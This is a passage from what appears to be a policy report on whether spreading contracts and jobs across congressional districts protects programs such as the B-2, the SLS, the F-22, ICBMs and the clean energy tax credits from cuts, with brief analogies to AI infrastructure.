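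The contractors lost less money than the cut in planes suggests. Spinney calculated that Cheney's cut would remove 43 percent of the bombers but only 19 percent of the cost, because most of the development money was already spent. The final 21 planes cost about $45 billion, so the program lost 84 percent of its planes but only about a third of its money. If spreading the work across many districts protected the program at all, it protected the spending more than the number of planes.

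Counts for the F-35, the fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for three of the armed services, vary even more. According to the caption of a map beside the Fallows passage, parts come from more than 90 districts, while the company has claimed suppliers in more than 45 states. The map may show only the larger suppliers, so the B-2 was not necessarily four times as widely spread as the F-35. William Hartung, an arms-industry analyst, examined the company's claims in 2014 and found that Texas and California had more than half of the jobs, while eleven of the states had fewer than a dozen jobs each.

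The F-35 program nevertheless has strong support in Congress. Scully, in *Action in Congress*, described "armies of lawmakers" from both parties who backed the F-35 and the KC-46 tanker. But members also had a military reason to support the F-35, because the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all planned to rely on it.

Most of the program for the B-21, the B-2's successor, was secret, but Air Force officials named seven of its suppliers at a press conference. POGO matched the suppliers' locations to members of the defense committees. For example, both of New Hampshire's senators sat on the Armed Services Committee, and BAE Systems has its electronics headquarters in their state. Such matches are easy to find because members from states with a large aerospace industry seek seats on those committees. Publishing the names is better evidence of political motives, since secrecy would have been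 normal.

### NASA's Moon rocket

The Space Launch System (SLS) is the rocket that carries astronauts toward the Moon in NASA's Artemis program. Congress created it in 2010, after President Obama tried to cancel an earlier Moon program. Boeing is the main contractor. *Boeing’s moon rocket faces uncertain future under Trump’s NASA* (Pashankar, 2026) reports that SLS costs about $4 billion per flight, four times the initial estimates, and that Artemis has suppliers in all 50 states.

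In May 2025 the White House proposed ending the SLS and its crew capsule, Orion, after three flights. Lobbyists for Boeing and for Lockheed Martin, which makes Orion, focused on two Texas Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Brian Babin. Each chairs a committee that oversees NASA, and Babin's district includes the Johnson Space Center near Houston. Pashankar reported that both men's constituencies relied heavily on the programs for jobs. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, manages the SLS. Huntsville's congressman, Dale Strong, sits on the House Appropriations Committee. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) credits him and three other members with leading the defense of NASA's funding on the committee.

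Job figures for the rocket alone are scarce. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, has spoken of hundreds of subcontractors and "tens of thousands of people". In an economic study, NASA credited its Moon and Mars effort with about 96,000 jobs nationwide in fiscal 2023. That total covers much more than the SLS and includes indirect jobs, such as those that depend on NASA workers' spending.

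Cruz acted first, leading a push in July 2025 that added about $10 billion for NASA to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending law. The SLS received $4.1 billion of this, in four yearly portions of $1.025 billion from fiscal 2026 to 2029, according to *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. Funding several years in advance weakens the yearly test that weapons programs face, because opponents would need to pass a new law to take the money away, whereas they could stop ordinary funding by leaving it out of the next bill.

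In January 2026 the two appropriations committees rejected the proposed termination. They told NASA to include an SLS-based option in any future competition for Artemis launches, unless Congress directed otherwise. They also barred the agency from moving the money elsewhere until a commercial alternative matched the capabilities of the SLS and Orion. The House passed the bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. With the July money, the rocket had about $2.3 billion for fiscal 2026.

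The vote margins are weak evidence of support for the rocket, because members were voting on a package that funded several departments. In the same package, Congress rejected most of the other cuts that the White House wanted at NASA. It gave the science budget $7.25 billion instead of the $3.9 billion requested, and it saved small missions such as New Horizons, which at $10 million cannot employ many people in any district. The SLS may well have survived as part of this general refusal to cut NASA.

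The same bill did end one NASA project, the Mars Sample Return mission, which NASA ran mainly from a laboratory in California and which had also suffered large cost increases. Its end fits the idea that a concentrated program is more vulnerable, but Kiraly gave another reason. NASA had no settled plan for the mission after two years of asking for ideas, and its previous administrator had left the decision to his successor, whereas the SLS was a working rocket.

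Defenders of the SLS could make a good case without mentioning jobs. It was the only available rocket that could do what NASA needed, and SpaceX and Blue Origin had yet to show that their rockets could reach the Moon. China was planning its own landing by the end of the decade. On April 1, 2026, the SLS launched four astronauts on a flight around the Moon. Babin said that day that "we need to use what we have", and that he would welcome a replacement once one existed. Texas would also benefit from a replacement, since SpaceX builds and launches its largest rocket there. Cruz and Babin therefore had local reasons to support either rocket, which makes it harder to attribute their position to SLS jobs.

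NASA's leadership had more success cutting parts of the program. In February 2026 Isaacman announced he was cancelling Boeing's multibillion-dollar contract for a more powerful upper stage, and in March he paused work on Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. Some of the lost work may return to the same places. By August, Marshall was planning a new upper stage for the rocket, according to Aerospace America's *Inside NASA Marshall’s progress on Artemis III hardware* (2026). In its next budget request, in April, the White House asked NASA to look for commercial alternatives to the SLS but set no date for retiring it.

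NASA was still using the rocket at the end of 2026. In July, *'Full steam ahead'* (Dinner, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing an SLS for Artemis III, a crewed mission due in 2027. In November, *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, 2026) described that mission as a test. Isaacman was openly hostile to the politics behind such programs. In a speech published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he promised no more programs "too big to fail" and no compromises to please "the lobby of suppliers".

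Six weeks later, on December 8, Cruz, Babin and the senior Democrats on their committees, Maria Cantwell and Zoe Lofgren, announced an agreement on a bill to set NASA's policy. According to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Congressional Leaders Announce Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement on NASA Authorization* (2026), the bill would keep the SLS and Orion available for a landing in 2028. That would extend the rocket's use beyond its third flight, after which the White House had wanted to stop flying it.

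Suppliers in all 50 states may have helped protect the program, but the members of Congress who did the most to defend it came from a few places with many NASA jobs, and some of them ran the relevant committees. This fits Thorpe's argument about dependence and the older evidence on committee seats better than it fits the idea that protection depends on how many districts have suppliers.

### How the F-22 lost

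The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin assembled in Marietta, Georgia. The company counted more than 1,000 suppliers in 44 states and said the plane supported 95,000 jobs. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that production would stop at 187 planes, down from the 750 the Air Force had once planned to buy.

The defense committees tried to keep the F-22 production line open. The House Armed Services Committee voted 31 to 30 for a first payment toward 12 more planes, and its Senate counterpart voted 13 to 11 to add $1.75 billion for seven. President Obama then threatened to veto any defense bill that paid for more F-22s. On July 21 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove the $1.75 billion. The House dropped its funding nine days later, and the last plane left the factory in 2011.

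At least 46 of the 58 Senate votes to end F-22 production came from states with F-22 suppliers, since the six states without suppliers had only 12 senators. This is strong evidence against the claim that breadth alone protects a program. A state with one small supplier counts as a host in Lockheed's figures, but it had little to lose from ending production.

Some senators from states with more at stake supported the plane. Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, led the fight for it. Fourteen Democrats voted to keep buying it, against the wishes of a popular president of their own party. They included Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built the engines, and both senators from Washington, where Boeing made part of the airframe. Local jobs seem to have led these Democrats to break with their party, but there were too few of them to win the vote.

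The plane's supporters needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and they did not have the votes of even half the Senate. Obama's veto threat was credible partly because the secretary of defense agreed with it, so Obama could have vetoed a defense bill without looking careless about defense.

Gates had already removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads in 2008, both of whom wanted more F-22s. He gave the mishandling of nuclear weapons as the reason, but their successors publicly supported the decision to stop at 187 planes. Members of Congress usually defend a weapon by quoting the service that wants it, and the F-22's supporters no longer had a serving Air Force chief to quote. Gates also pointed out that the F-22 had not flown a single mission in Iraq or Afghanistan.

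Gates also offered the industry other work. The Pentagon was speeding up F-35 purchases, and he said direct employment on that plane would rise from 38,000 in 2009 to 82,000 in 2011. Lockheed Martin was the main contractor for both fighters, so it had much less reason to fight than a company about to lose its only product.

The F-22 case does not transfer easily to AI. Congress and the president had to agree on new money for the F-22 each year, so a determined president could stop the program by refusing. A private data center needs no annual appropriation, so it normally stays open if the president and Congress disagree about closing it, and a president who wants it open can veto a bill to close it.

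Cheney's record as defense secretary also shows how much the procedure matters. In January 1991 he cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft on his own authority, after its contractors fell far behind schedule and over budget. He also tried for years to cut the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, from the budget, but Congress kept funding it and the military still flies it.

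### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was planned as the world's largest particle accelerator, housed in a 54-mile circular tunnel. Twenty-five states submitted proposals to host it, and in November 1988 the Department of Energy chose a site around Waxahachie, Texas.

Supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider benefited from uncertainty while its site was undecided, since legislators from two dozen states could hope for thousands of jobs. After Texas was chosen in November 1988, only that state could expect them. As with the base-closure laws, a majority was easier to assemble before anyone knew which districts would gain or lose.

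The project's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. The House voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150. The Senate again voted to continue it, but in October the House rejected a compromise that would have kept its funding. Congress ended the project that month, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

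On June 23, 1993, the day before it voted against the collider, the House kept NASA's planned space station alive by one vote, 216 to 215. Like the collider, the station was over budget and had many critics among scientists. But it had large contractors or NASA centers in Alabama, California, Florida and Texas, so more delegations had a substantial payroll to defend.

Geography only partly explains the station's survival. President Clinton had just had it redesigned to save money, and foreign partners were already contributing. The collider's managers had sought large foreign contributions and mostly failed to get them. Texas had also lost much of its influence after George H. W. Bush left the White House and Lloyd Bentsen left the Senate to become Treasury secretary.

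Although the collider had a single site, its supporters advertised contracts with firms and universities in most states, as Northrop had done for the B-2. This did not persuade enough members of Congress, probably because most of the contracts were small and the main reward, a permanent laboratory, would still go to Texas.

### Whether contracts change votes

Political scientists have tested whether contracts affect how members of Congress vote. They usually take a vote on a weapon and check whether members whose constituencies had more of the work were more likely to support it, after controlling for party and ideology. If local jobs drive votes, a dovish member with a large factory at home should be more likely to support the weapon than a dovish member without one.

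Richard Fleisher's *Economic Benefit, Ideology, and Senate Voting on the B-1 Bomber* (1985) applied this method to the bomber that preceded the B-2. He compared senators' votes with the B-1 work in their states and with their general ideology. Ideology predicted the votes much better, and local benefits made at most a modest difference. James Lindsay's *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990) extended the test to House and Senate votes on a range of strategic weapons (those built for nuclear war or for defense against it). He also found that members' policy views explained their votes far better than local economic interests did.

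In *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), Kenneth Mayer studied how the Pentagon and its contractors decide where work goes. He found little sign that the Pentagon awarded major contracts to reward or win over particular members of Congress. Work went mostly where firms already had the skills and factories. If so, a contractor's map showing suppliers in more than forty states may mainly show where the American aerospace industry is, and the contractor's political effort lies in publicizing the map.

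Thorpe (2014) set out to measure how much a district depends on defense money, which she thought such studies had missed. In the introduction to her book, *Perpetuating the US Military Economy*, she explains that earlier researchers also had poor data on private contractors. She compiled a dataset of where the leading defense firms had facilities, and used federal procurement records and mapping software to trace the money to subcontractors, who eventually receive most of it. Defense work had spread into rural and semi-rural areas with few other industries, and it was there that she found an effect on members' support for military spending.

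Her result can explain why earlier tests found so little. If only a minority of districts depend heavily on defense work, averaging over all members can hide their effect. Her result also implies a trade-off for contractors, because dividing the work among more districts makes each one less dependent on it.

Thorpe also observes that Congress did not eliminate a single weapons production line after the Soviet Union fell, although presidents and generals said many were unnecessary. B-2 production did stop, at 21 planes, but President Bush had proposed stopping at 20 in 1992, so her point about Congress may still hold.

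Ideology predicts votes better than contracts do, partly because most members have settled opinions about war, deficits and the usefulness of bombers, while a typical district's share of any one weapon is small. Some of the gap comes from how researchers measure ideology. The usual scores summarize a member's past votes, often including votes on weapons, so they are bound to predict later votes on weapons fairly well. A district with many defense workers may also be more likely to elect a hawk, in which case an analysis that holds ideology constant would remove part of the local effect it was meant to find.

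The effect of very wide distribution is also hard to detect statistically. When 383 of 435 districts have some of the work, as with the B-2, having a supplier cannot explain why members split. If suppliers had made all 383 members slightly more favorable, a comparison between members would show almost nothing, because few members had no supplier. The null results are therefore stronger evidence against the power of large local contracts than against the power of spreading work widely.

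Even a clear correlation between contracts and support for military spending would not show which came first. Members who already favor military spending may seek out contracts, and may get seats on the committees that influence them. In a 1999 study of state data, Thomas Carsey and Barry Rundquist found that states with more defense work were more likely to gain seats on the defense committees, and that those seats then brought in more work. With effects in both directions, contracts and support would rise together even if no contract had changed a member's vote.

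The most informative members of Congress are those whose local interests conflict with their general views. Alan Cranston, a liberal senator from California and a prominent advocate of arms control, supported the B-1, which Rockwell built in his state. His position is difficult to explain without the jobs. Dellums opposed the B-2, although California stood to gain more from it than any other state. However, he represented Oakland and Berkeley, more than 300 miles north of Northrop's main B-2 plants in Pico Rivera and Palmdale.

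## The four-state coalition for land-based nuclear missiles

The main defenders of America's land-based nuclear missiles come from only four states, yet they have resisted cuts since the 1990s. The F-22 fighter had suppliers in 44 states and was still ended, so the number of host states does not by itself decide such disputes.

### Missiles, bases and jobs

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach targets around the globe about 30 minutes after launch, and nobody can recall it in flight. The United States keeps 400 on duty, all Minuteman IIIs, a model that entered service in 1970. They form one leg of the nuclear "triad", alongside submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) places their silos in five states: North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming, Colorado and Nebraska. Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, Malmstrom in Montana and F.E. Warren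 in Wyoming operate the missiles. Hill Air Force Base in Utah manages their upkeep and replacement.

The nearby cities are small, with 60,000 to 65,000 people each in Cheyenne and Great Falls and fewer than 50,000 in Minot. *Inside the ICBM Lobby*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes the missiles, acknowledges that the bases provide a significant share of local employment. When the missiles arrived in the 1960s, the federal government paved dirt roads, rebuilt bridges and upgraded telephone and power lines in the surrounding countryside, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Firing nuclear missiles from the pork barrel*.

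Northrop Grumman, the contractor for the Sentinel missile that will replace Minuteman, said in 2019 that development would create about 10,000 jobs nationwide, roughly a tenth of what Lockheed Martin claimed for the F-22. Utah's government said the work could bring the state "up to 2,250 jobs" over 20 years but published no evidence for this. The state and the company have blocked access to the subsidy agreement that contains the job targets.

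The Quincy Institute points out that cancelling Sentinel would not by itself remove jobs at the missile bases. But the Minuteman missiles will eventually wear out, so the host states need a replacement if they want to keep the bases.

### What the senators won and lost

The Senate ICBM Coalition consists of the senators from Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming and Utah. Senators from Louisiana, which houses the command that runs the missiles, sometimes join them. Colorado and Nebraska have silos but no missile base, and their senators are not regular members. This suggests that membership depends more on the payroll than on having missiles in the state.

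The coalition formed in the 1990s, around the time the Clinton administration considered eliminating ICBMs. A group of senators lobbied the administration to drop the idea, and it did. In 2006 the coalition persuaded Congress to plan to retire the Minuteman missile in 2030 instead of 2040, although Air Force leaders had said that upgrades could keep it working until 2040. The Federation of American Scientists' *Removing Arbitrary Deployment Quotas for Nuclear Force Posture* argues that the earlier retirement date brought forward the purchase of a new missile.

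The coalition lost its next dispute. The Bush administration wanted to cut the force from 500 missiles to 450 by closing a Malmstrom squadron whose equipment was different from the other squadrons' and more expensive. Coalition senators added obstacles to the closure in the annual defense bill, but the squadron closed anyway.

The coalition's senators had more leverage over President Obama, who needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. They used their votes to bargain for a smaller cut in ICBMs and a promise to replace or modernize all three legs of the nuclear triad. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. The Air Force later removed 50 missiles but kept the empty silos in working order, so no base lost a squadron.

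In 2013 the administration concluded that the country could manage with a third fewer deployed nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon considered a larger cut to the ICBM force. The law required an environmental study before the Pentagon could eliminate any silos, so coalition senators added a ban on that study to the defense bill. Mandatory studies had delayed base closures after 1977, but this time Congress blocked the cut by forbidding the study.

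Much of this history comes from the coalition's critics, but the senators took credit for the 2013 result, announcing that "pressure from the coalition forced the department to back off". They may have exaggerated to impress voters. They were also fairly open about their motives. In a white paper published in 2016, they made a strategic case for the new missile and acknowledged "strong local interests in the ICBM mission".

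### How the floor became permanent

The law protecting the missiles has become stricter in three steps. In 2005 the Senate unanimously adopted an amendment from Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, declaring it US policy to "continue to deploy a force of 500" ICBMs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No QDR Cuts to the ICBM Force* notes that the amendment made an exception for unanticipated strategic developments. As a statement of policy, the amendment had little binding effect, and the Malmstrom squadron closed within a few years.

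Starting in fiscal year 2017, Congress instead used its control of spending. Each annual defense act barred the Pentagon from using that year's money to reduce the force below 400 missiles. The ban was legally binding but lapsed unless Congress renewed it. Renewal was fairly easy because Congress passes a defense act every year and coalition members sat on committees that shape defense policy and spending. A president who objected would have had to veto the entire act.

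In December 2025 Congress made the floor permanent. The U.S. Code's *Policy; composition; aircraft authorization* now requires the Air Force to keep at least 400 ICBMs "operationally available" and to spread them among at least 150 silos at each of the three bases, which the law names by county and state. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that opponents could defeat the old floor if Congress left one provision out of one bill, but must now pass a new law.

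A bill to cut the missiles would be hard to pass. In the Senate, 41 members can normally block a bill by refusing to end debate, and the coalition supplies eight of them. If the president wants to keep the missiles, 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. A president who wants fewer missiles cannot order the cut alone, although Defense Secretary McNamara could close bases that way in the 1960s.

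The minimum for each base also prevents the Pentagon from dividing the coalition. Without it, a president could offer to spare Minot and F.E. Warren in exchange for closing silos at Malmstrom, as the Bush administration did when it cut a single squadron there. Now any cut below 150 silos at one base requires changing the law that protects all three.

The same section of the code protects several kinds of aircraft, but usually with a time limit or an exception, while the missile floor has neither. For example, it forbids the Air Force from retiring F-22s until the end of September 2027, with a few exceptions. A separate provision of the 2025 act, reproduced in the Association of Air Force Missileers' *NDAA 2026* (2025), also barred the Pentagon for one year from spending money even to "prepare to reduce" the number of missiles or their readiness to launch.

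Congress could most easily protect AI infrastructure in this way where the government owns or rents the computers. For example, it could require an agency to maintain a minimum amount of computing capacity in named counties.

### Sentinel's cost and its status in 2026

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that each Sentinel missile would cost at least 37 percent more than planned, or $162 million instead of $118 million in 2020 dollars. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the Pentagon must end a program with an overrun that large unless it certifies that the program is essential and manageable and that no cheaper alternative exists. The act makes termination the default, but the Pentagon, which chose the missile, decides whether to make an exception.

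The Pentagon certified Sentinel in July 2024, although its cost estimate for the whole program had risen to $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 figure. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said officials knew the costs but also knew the risks of not modernizing. The Pentagon withdrew the program's "Milestone B" approval, which permits a weapon to enter engineering and manufacturing development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program, but work continued under the existing contract. *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight* (Liang, 2026) reports that Congress authorized $5.3 billion for Sentinel for fiscal 2026, $1.2 billion more than President Trump had requested.

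Officials blame the overrun on construction rather than the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to upgrade, and in 2025 it decided to build 450 new ones. It may buy land for up to 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The 2025 law prevents it from saving money by building fewer silos.

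Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota has pressed the Air Force to plan for construction at all three bases at once. *Hoeven Organizes Meeting with ICBM Director, Task Force 21 to Help Accelerate* (2025), a statement from his office, says this would save time and money. Building at all three together would also mean that no host state had to go last and risk cuts by a later Congress.

The Sentinel program made technical progress in 2026, but its cost remained uncertain. The Air Force assembled an inert test missile in September and planned the first flight tests for 2027 (Stassis, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). In February, GAO had projected the first flight for March 2028, four years late (The Washington Times, 2026). General Dale White, who oversees the program, replied that GAO's report "does not reflect where we are today" (Defense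 One, 2026).

White told Congress in April that a new cost estimate would be complete by the summer. The estimate was still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On December 5 an official said the Pentagon was close to renewing the development approval (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). The Air Force hopes to have the first missiles in service in the early 2030s.

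### Whether the country needs the missiles

Critics worry most about an accidental war. Silos cannot move, and Russia knows where they are. A president who receives warning of an attack therefore has only minutes to launch the missiles or risk losing them. On June 3, 1980, American computers showed 220 incoming Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to phone President Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. Investigators later traced it to a 46-cent chip. William Perry, defense secretary under Clinton, called ICBMs "some of the most dangerous weapons in the world" and thought blundering into a nuclear war was more likely than a surprise attack.

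Critics also think the missiles are unnecessary. Submarines are extremely hard to find, and the physicist David Wright argues that their missiles are now at least as accurate as ICBMs and that their communications are secure. If so, the country could save most of Sentinel's $141 billion and still have enough weapons to deter an attack.

Supporters argue that the silos make a disarming attack much harder. To destroy 450 hardened silos, an enemy would need to fire hundreds of warheads at the middle of the United States, which would certainly provoke retaliation. Without the silos, the enemy could concentrate on a few bomber bases and submarine ports. The country would then rely mostly on submarines at sea, and a breakthrough in detecting them, or a fault in their missiles, could disable much of the deterrent at once. Rebuilding a land-based force would take decades. This argument favors having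 many silos, so the 450 minimum has a military rationale as well as a local one.

China's nuclear buildup has strengthened the supporters' case. Each Minuteman can carry three warheads instead of one, so the United States could enlarge its arsenal fairly quickly. The Biden administration concluded in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that the three legs of the triad complement each other and that any alternative to Sentinel "would increase risk and cost".

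Supporters can also respond to the worry about early launch by saying that a president could wait, because the submarines would survive to retaliate. Critics use the same fact to argue that the silos are unnecessary. The two sides disagree mainly about how a frightened president would behave with only a few minutes to decide and how long submarines will stay hidden, and neither question has a reliable answer.

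The supporters' claims about Minuteman's age look weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* quotes Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, as telling reporters in 2021 that "you cannot life-extend Minuteman III". The Air Force may now operate it through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, though GAO warned in 2025 that this carries risks. The floor itself makes extending the missile's life harder, because with a smaller force the Air Force could use parts from retired missiles to keep the others working.

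### How much local interest explains

Successive administrations of both parties have wanted ICBMs, so the missiles' survival is weak evidence of the coalition's power. The Pentagon chose to replace Minuteman after a study in 2014, certified Sentinel when the law would have let it end the program, and requested another $4.6 billion for fiscal 2027. A senator from a state without missiles could have supported all of this on strategic grounds.

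The coalition's influence is easier to see in cases where it disagreed with the executive. It lost over the Malmstrom squadron, when it had only a policy statement and some obstacles in a defense bill. It did better in 2010, when the president needed its votes for a treaty, and in 2013, when it could ban a study that the law required. The states' interests were much the same each time, so the results probably differed because of the procedural powers the coalition had in each case.

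The four states' eight senators still need allies, although equal representation gives them 8 percent of Senate seats, compared with less than 2 percent of House seats. Other senators have their own weapons programs to protect. At a 2023 hearing on nuclear strategy, members from Arizona, Nevada, Alabama and Missouri praised weapons or facilities in their states, according to the Quincy Institute. In June 2026, a North Dakota Republican and a Democrat whose Washington district includes a submarine base launched a House caucus for the whole nuclear triad, according to Ripon Advance's *Fedorchak launches bipartisan caucus to modernize U.S. nuclear shield* (2026). Submarines are the critics' main alternative to ICBMs, so an alliance between supporters of the two makes it harder for critics to set them against each other.

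Contractors lobby well beyond the four states. Northrop Grumman and its ten largest Sentinel subcontractors gave over $87 million to congressional candidates over four election cycles, but only about $443,000 went to members of the coalition. The companies have many other contracts to protect, so most of the money may have had little to do with Sentinel. They also had little need to persuade the coalition's senators, who already wanted the missile.

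Public opinion has had little visible effect. The Arms Control Association's *Inside the ICBM Lobby* cites a poll in which 60 percent of Americans favored forgoing a new ICBM, eliminating ICBMs or eliminating all nuclear weapons. Few of them are likely to choose a senator over this issue, but a voter in Great Falls might. Even there, the missiles do not guarantee reelection. Jon Tester of Montana, one of the coalition's most powerful members, lost his seat in 2024, but Congress still made the floor permanent a year later.

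Without the coalition, the United States would probably still have land-based missiles, but it might have fewer and might have closed one of the three bases.

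## The repeal of clean energy tax credits in 2025

Unlike the land-based missiles, clean energy subsidies did not have strong support in both parties. Congress cut most of them in 2025, and all but two House Republicans voted for the final bill, even though most of the investment the subsidies supported was going to Republican districts. This is the strongest recent case against the idea that spreading a program's benefits across districts protects it.

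### The bet on Republican districts

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, President Biden's main climate law, passed with no Republican votes and created or expanded 20 tax credits. Power companies could claim them for building wind and solar plants, manufacturers for producing batteries and solar panels, and households for buying electric cars or home solar panels. Most of the credits would have lasted until at least 2032, so ending them early required a new law.

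Biden's advisers hoped that factories in Republican areas would make the act hard to repeal. *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it* (Olorunnipa) quotes one of them, Bharat Ramamurti, on the aim of creating "the maximum political constituency for this program". In December 2024, after Donald Trump had won the presidency again, Biden still expected the plan to work and told an audience in Washington, "Show me the most conservative Republicans willing to take away the factories."

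Private companies chose the sites, so the administration had less control over locations than a weapons contractor has over its suppliers. Many companies picked Republican areas because these had open land and the Southeast was already growing fast, according to Inside Climate News' *What Does the ‘Big Beautiful’ Debate Tell Us About the Politics*. The act also offered a bonus for building in places that had relied on fossil fuels.

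The best-documented estimate of how the investment was distributed comes from *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford's Smith School that matched publicly announced private projects to their congressional districts. Companies announced $421 billion of investment between August 2022 and September 2024. Of this, $327 billion, or 78 percent, was in Republican districts, although Republicans held only about half the seats. The research firm Atlas Public Policy found that Republican districts had about three-quarters of the investment in manufacturing alone. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts 85 percent of investment and 68 percent of jobs in Republican districts but does not describe a method. All these figures include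 money that companies had promised but not yet spent.

The investment was also uneven among Republican districts. By Mihan and Fankhauser's figures, the top 25 had more than half of the Republican total, averaging about $7 billion each. The other 195 averaged under $800 million.

### A forecast of 32 possible rebels

In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser tried to predict which House Republicans might vote against a full repeal. They scored members on the clean energy investment announced in their district, how competitive the district was, and their lifetime voting record as rated by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Fourteen members had already declared their opposition in an August 2024 letter. Mihan and Fankhauser used the scores to identify another 18, for a total of 32.

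Republicans had a majority of only a few seats, so Mihan and Fankhauser thought this group could probably preserve the act in amended form. They also warned that party leaders might pressure even the letter's signers into voting yes.

The forecast predicted who would publicly defend the credits much better than who would vote against the bill. Of the 21 House Republicans who signed a new letter in March defending the credits, 18 were on the list of 32. But in July, 31 of the 32 voted for the bill. The exception was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, whose district had no investment according to the Oxford data. His vote was probably not about the credits, since in May he had supported the House's first version, which treated wind and solar more harshly.

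Investment alone was a worse predictor of support for the credits. Of the 25 Republicans whose districts had the most investment, only two signed the March letter, while four signed a May letter demanding full repeal, including Paul Gosar of Arizona, whose district had $8.7 billion.

### Letters and votes

The 21 House Republicans who wrote to the chair of the tax-writing committee on March 9, 2025 asked for "targeted and pragmatic" changes that would not undo private investments. Siegel and Bikales (2025), in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits*, reported that the signers might oppose the party's budget bill if it ended the credits, but the letter contained no such threat. Within days one signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, gave up any leverage he had by telling reporters, "For me, it's not a red line" (Brugger, 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*).

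On May 1, 38 House Republicans called for full repeal and complained that "parochial interests" were undermining Trump's promise to end the subsidies. They argued that keeping even one of the eight main subsidies could lead to keeping them all, because each faction would defend its own. They feared the kind of bargain that Weingast's model predicts, in which everyone's project survives.

That bargain did not form. The committee proposed to phase out the credits, and fourteen of the March signers were soon negotiating over how they would end. On May 14 the fourteen commended the committee for "reasonable phase-out schedules" but sought three changes. The Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans' *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (2025) lists them. Companies would get more time to replace Chinese and other restricted suppliers, projects would qualify by the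 date they began construction rather than operation, and companies could keep selling their credits to other firms throughout the phase-out.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present". One Republican could have defeated it by switching from yes to no. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that thirteen of the fourteen voted yes. The other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support the bill.

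The three Republicans who broke ranks wanted deeper cuts. Warren Davidson and Thomas Massie voted no and cited the deficit, and Andy Harris voted present, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’* (2025). All three had signed the letter for full repeal. Party leaders had good reason to bargain with members who might actually vote no, and the final negotiations sped up the phase-outs.

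In June Kiggans and a dozen other House Republicans sent the Senate a letter asking it to soften the bill, although ESG Dive reported that she supported it even without changes. They objected that wind and solar projects would lose the credits unless construction began within 60 days. The Senate extended the deadline to 12 months and dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar.

The Senate then passed the bill on July 1 by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking a tie. Of the four Republican senators who had warned against full repeal in an April 2025 letter, only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. Two other Republicans also voted no, so any one of the other three signers could have defeated the bill by joining them. Tillis had also criticized the bill's cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced two days before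 the vote that he would not run again.

The House approved the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214. Massie and Fitzpatrick were the only Republicans to vote no, according to *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy* (Hutzler and Peller, 2025). If two more Republicans had voted no, the vote would have been tied, which defeats a bill in the House.

Atlas also identified the 20 districts due to receive the most investment under the manufacturing credit. Republicans represented 17 of them, and Olorunnipa reported that all 17 members had voted for the bill. They almost certainly did so again on July 3, when the only Republicans to vote no were Massie, who had already voted no in May, and Fitzpatrick, whose district had no recorded investment. If local benefits reliably protected programs, at least some of these 17 members should have voted against the bill.

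### What Congress cut and kept

The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its second part. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the savings for periods ending in 2033 or 2034.

| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (three credits) | Ended them for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | $190 billion |
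| Home solar and home efficiency | Ended them after December 2025 | $99 billion |
| New clean power plants | Wind and solar must begin construction before July 5, 2026 or operate before 2028; other types get longer | $152 billion |
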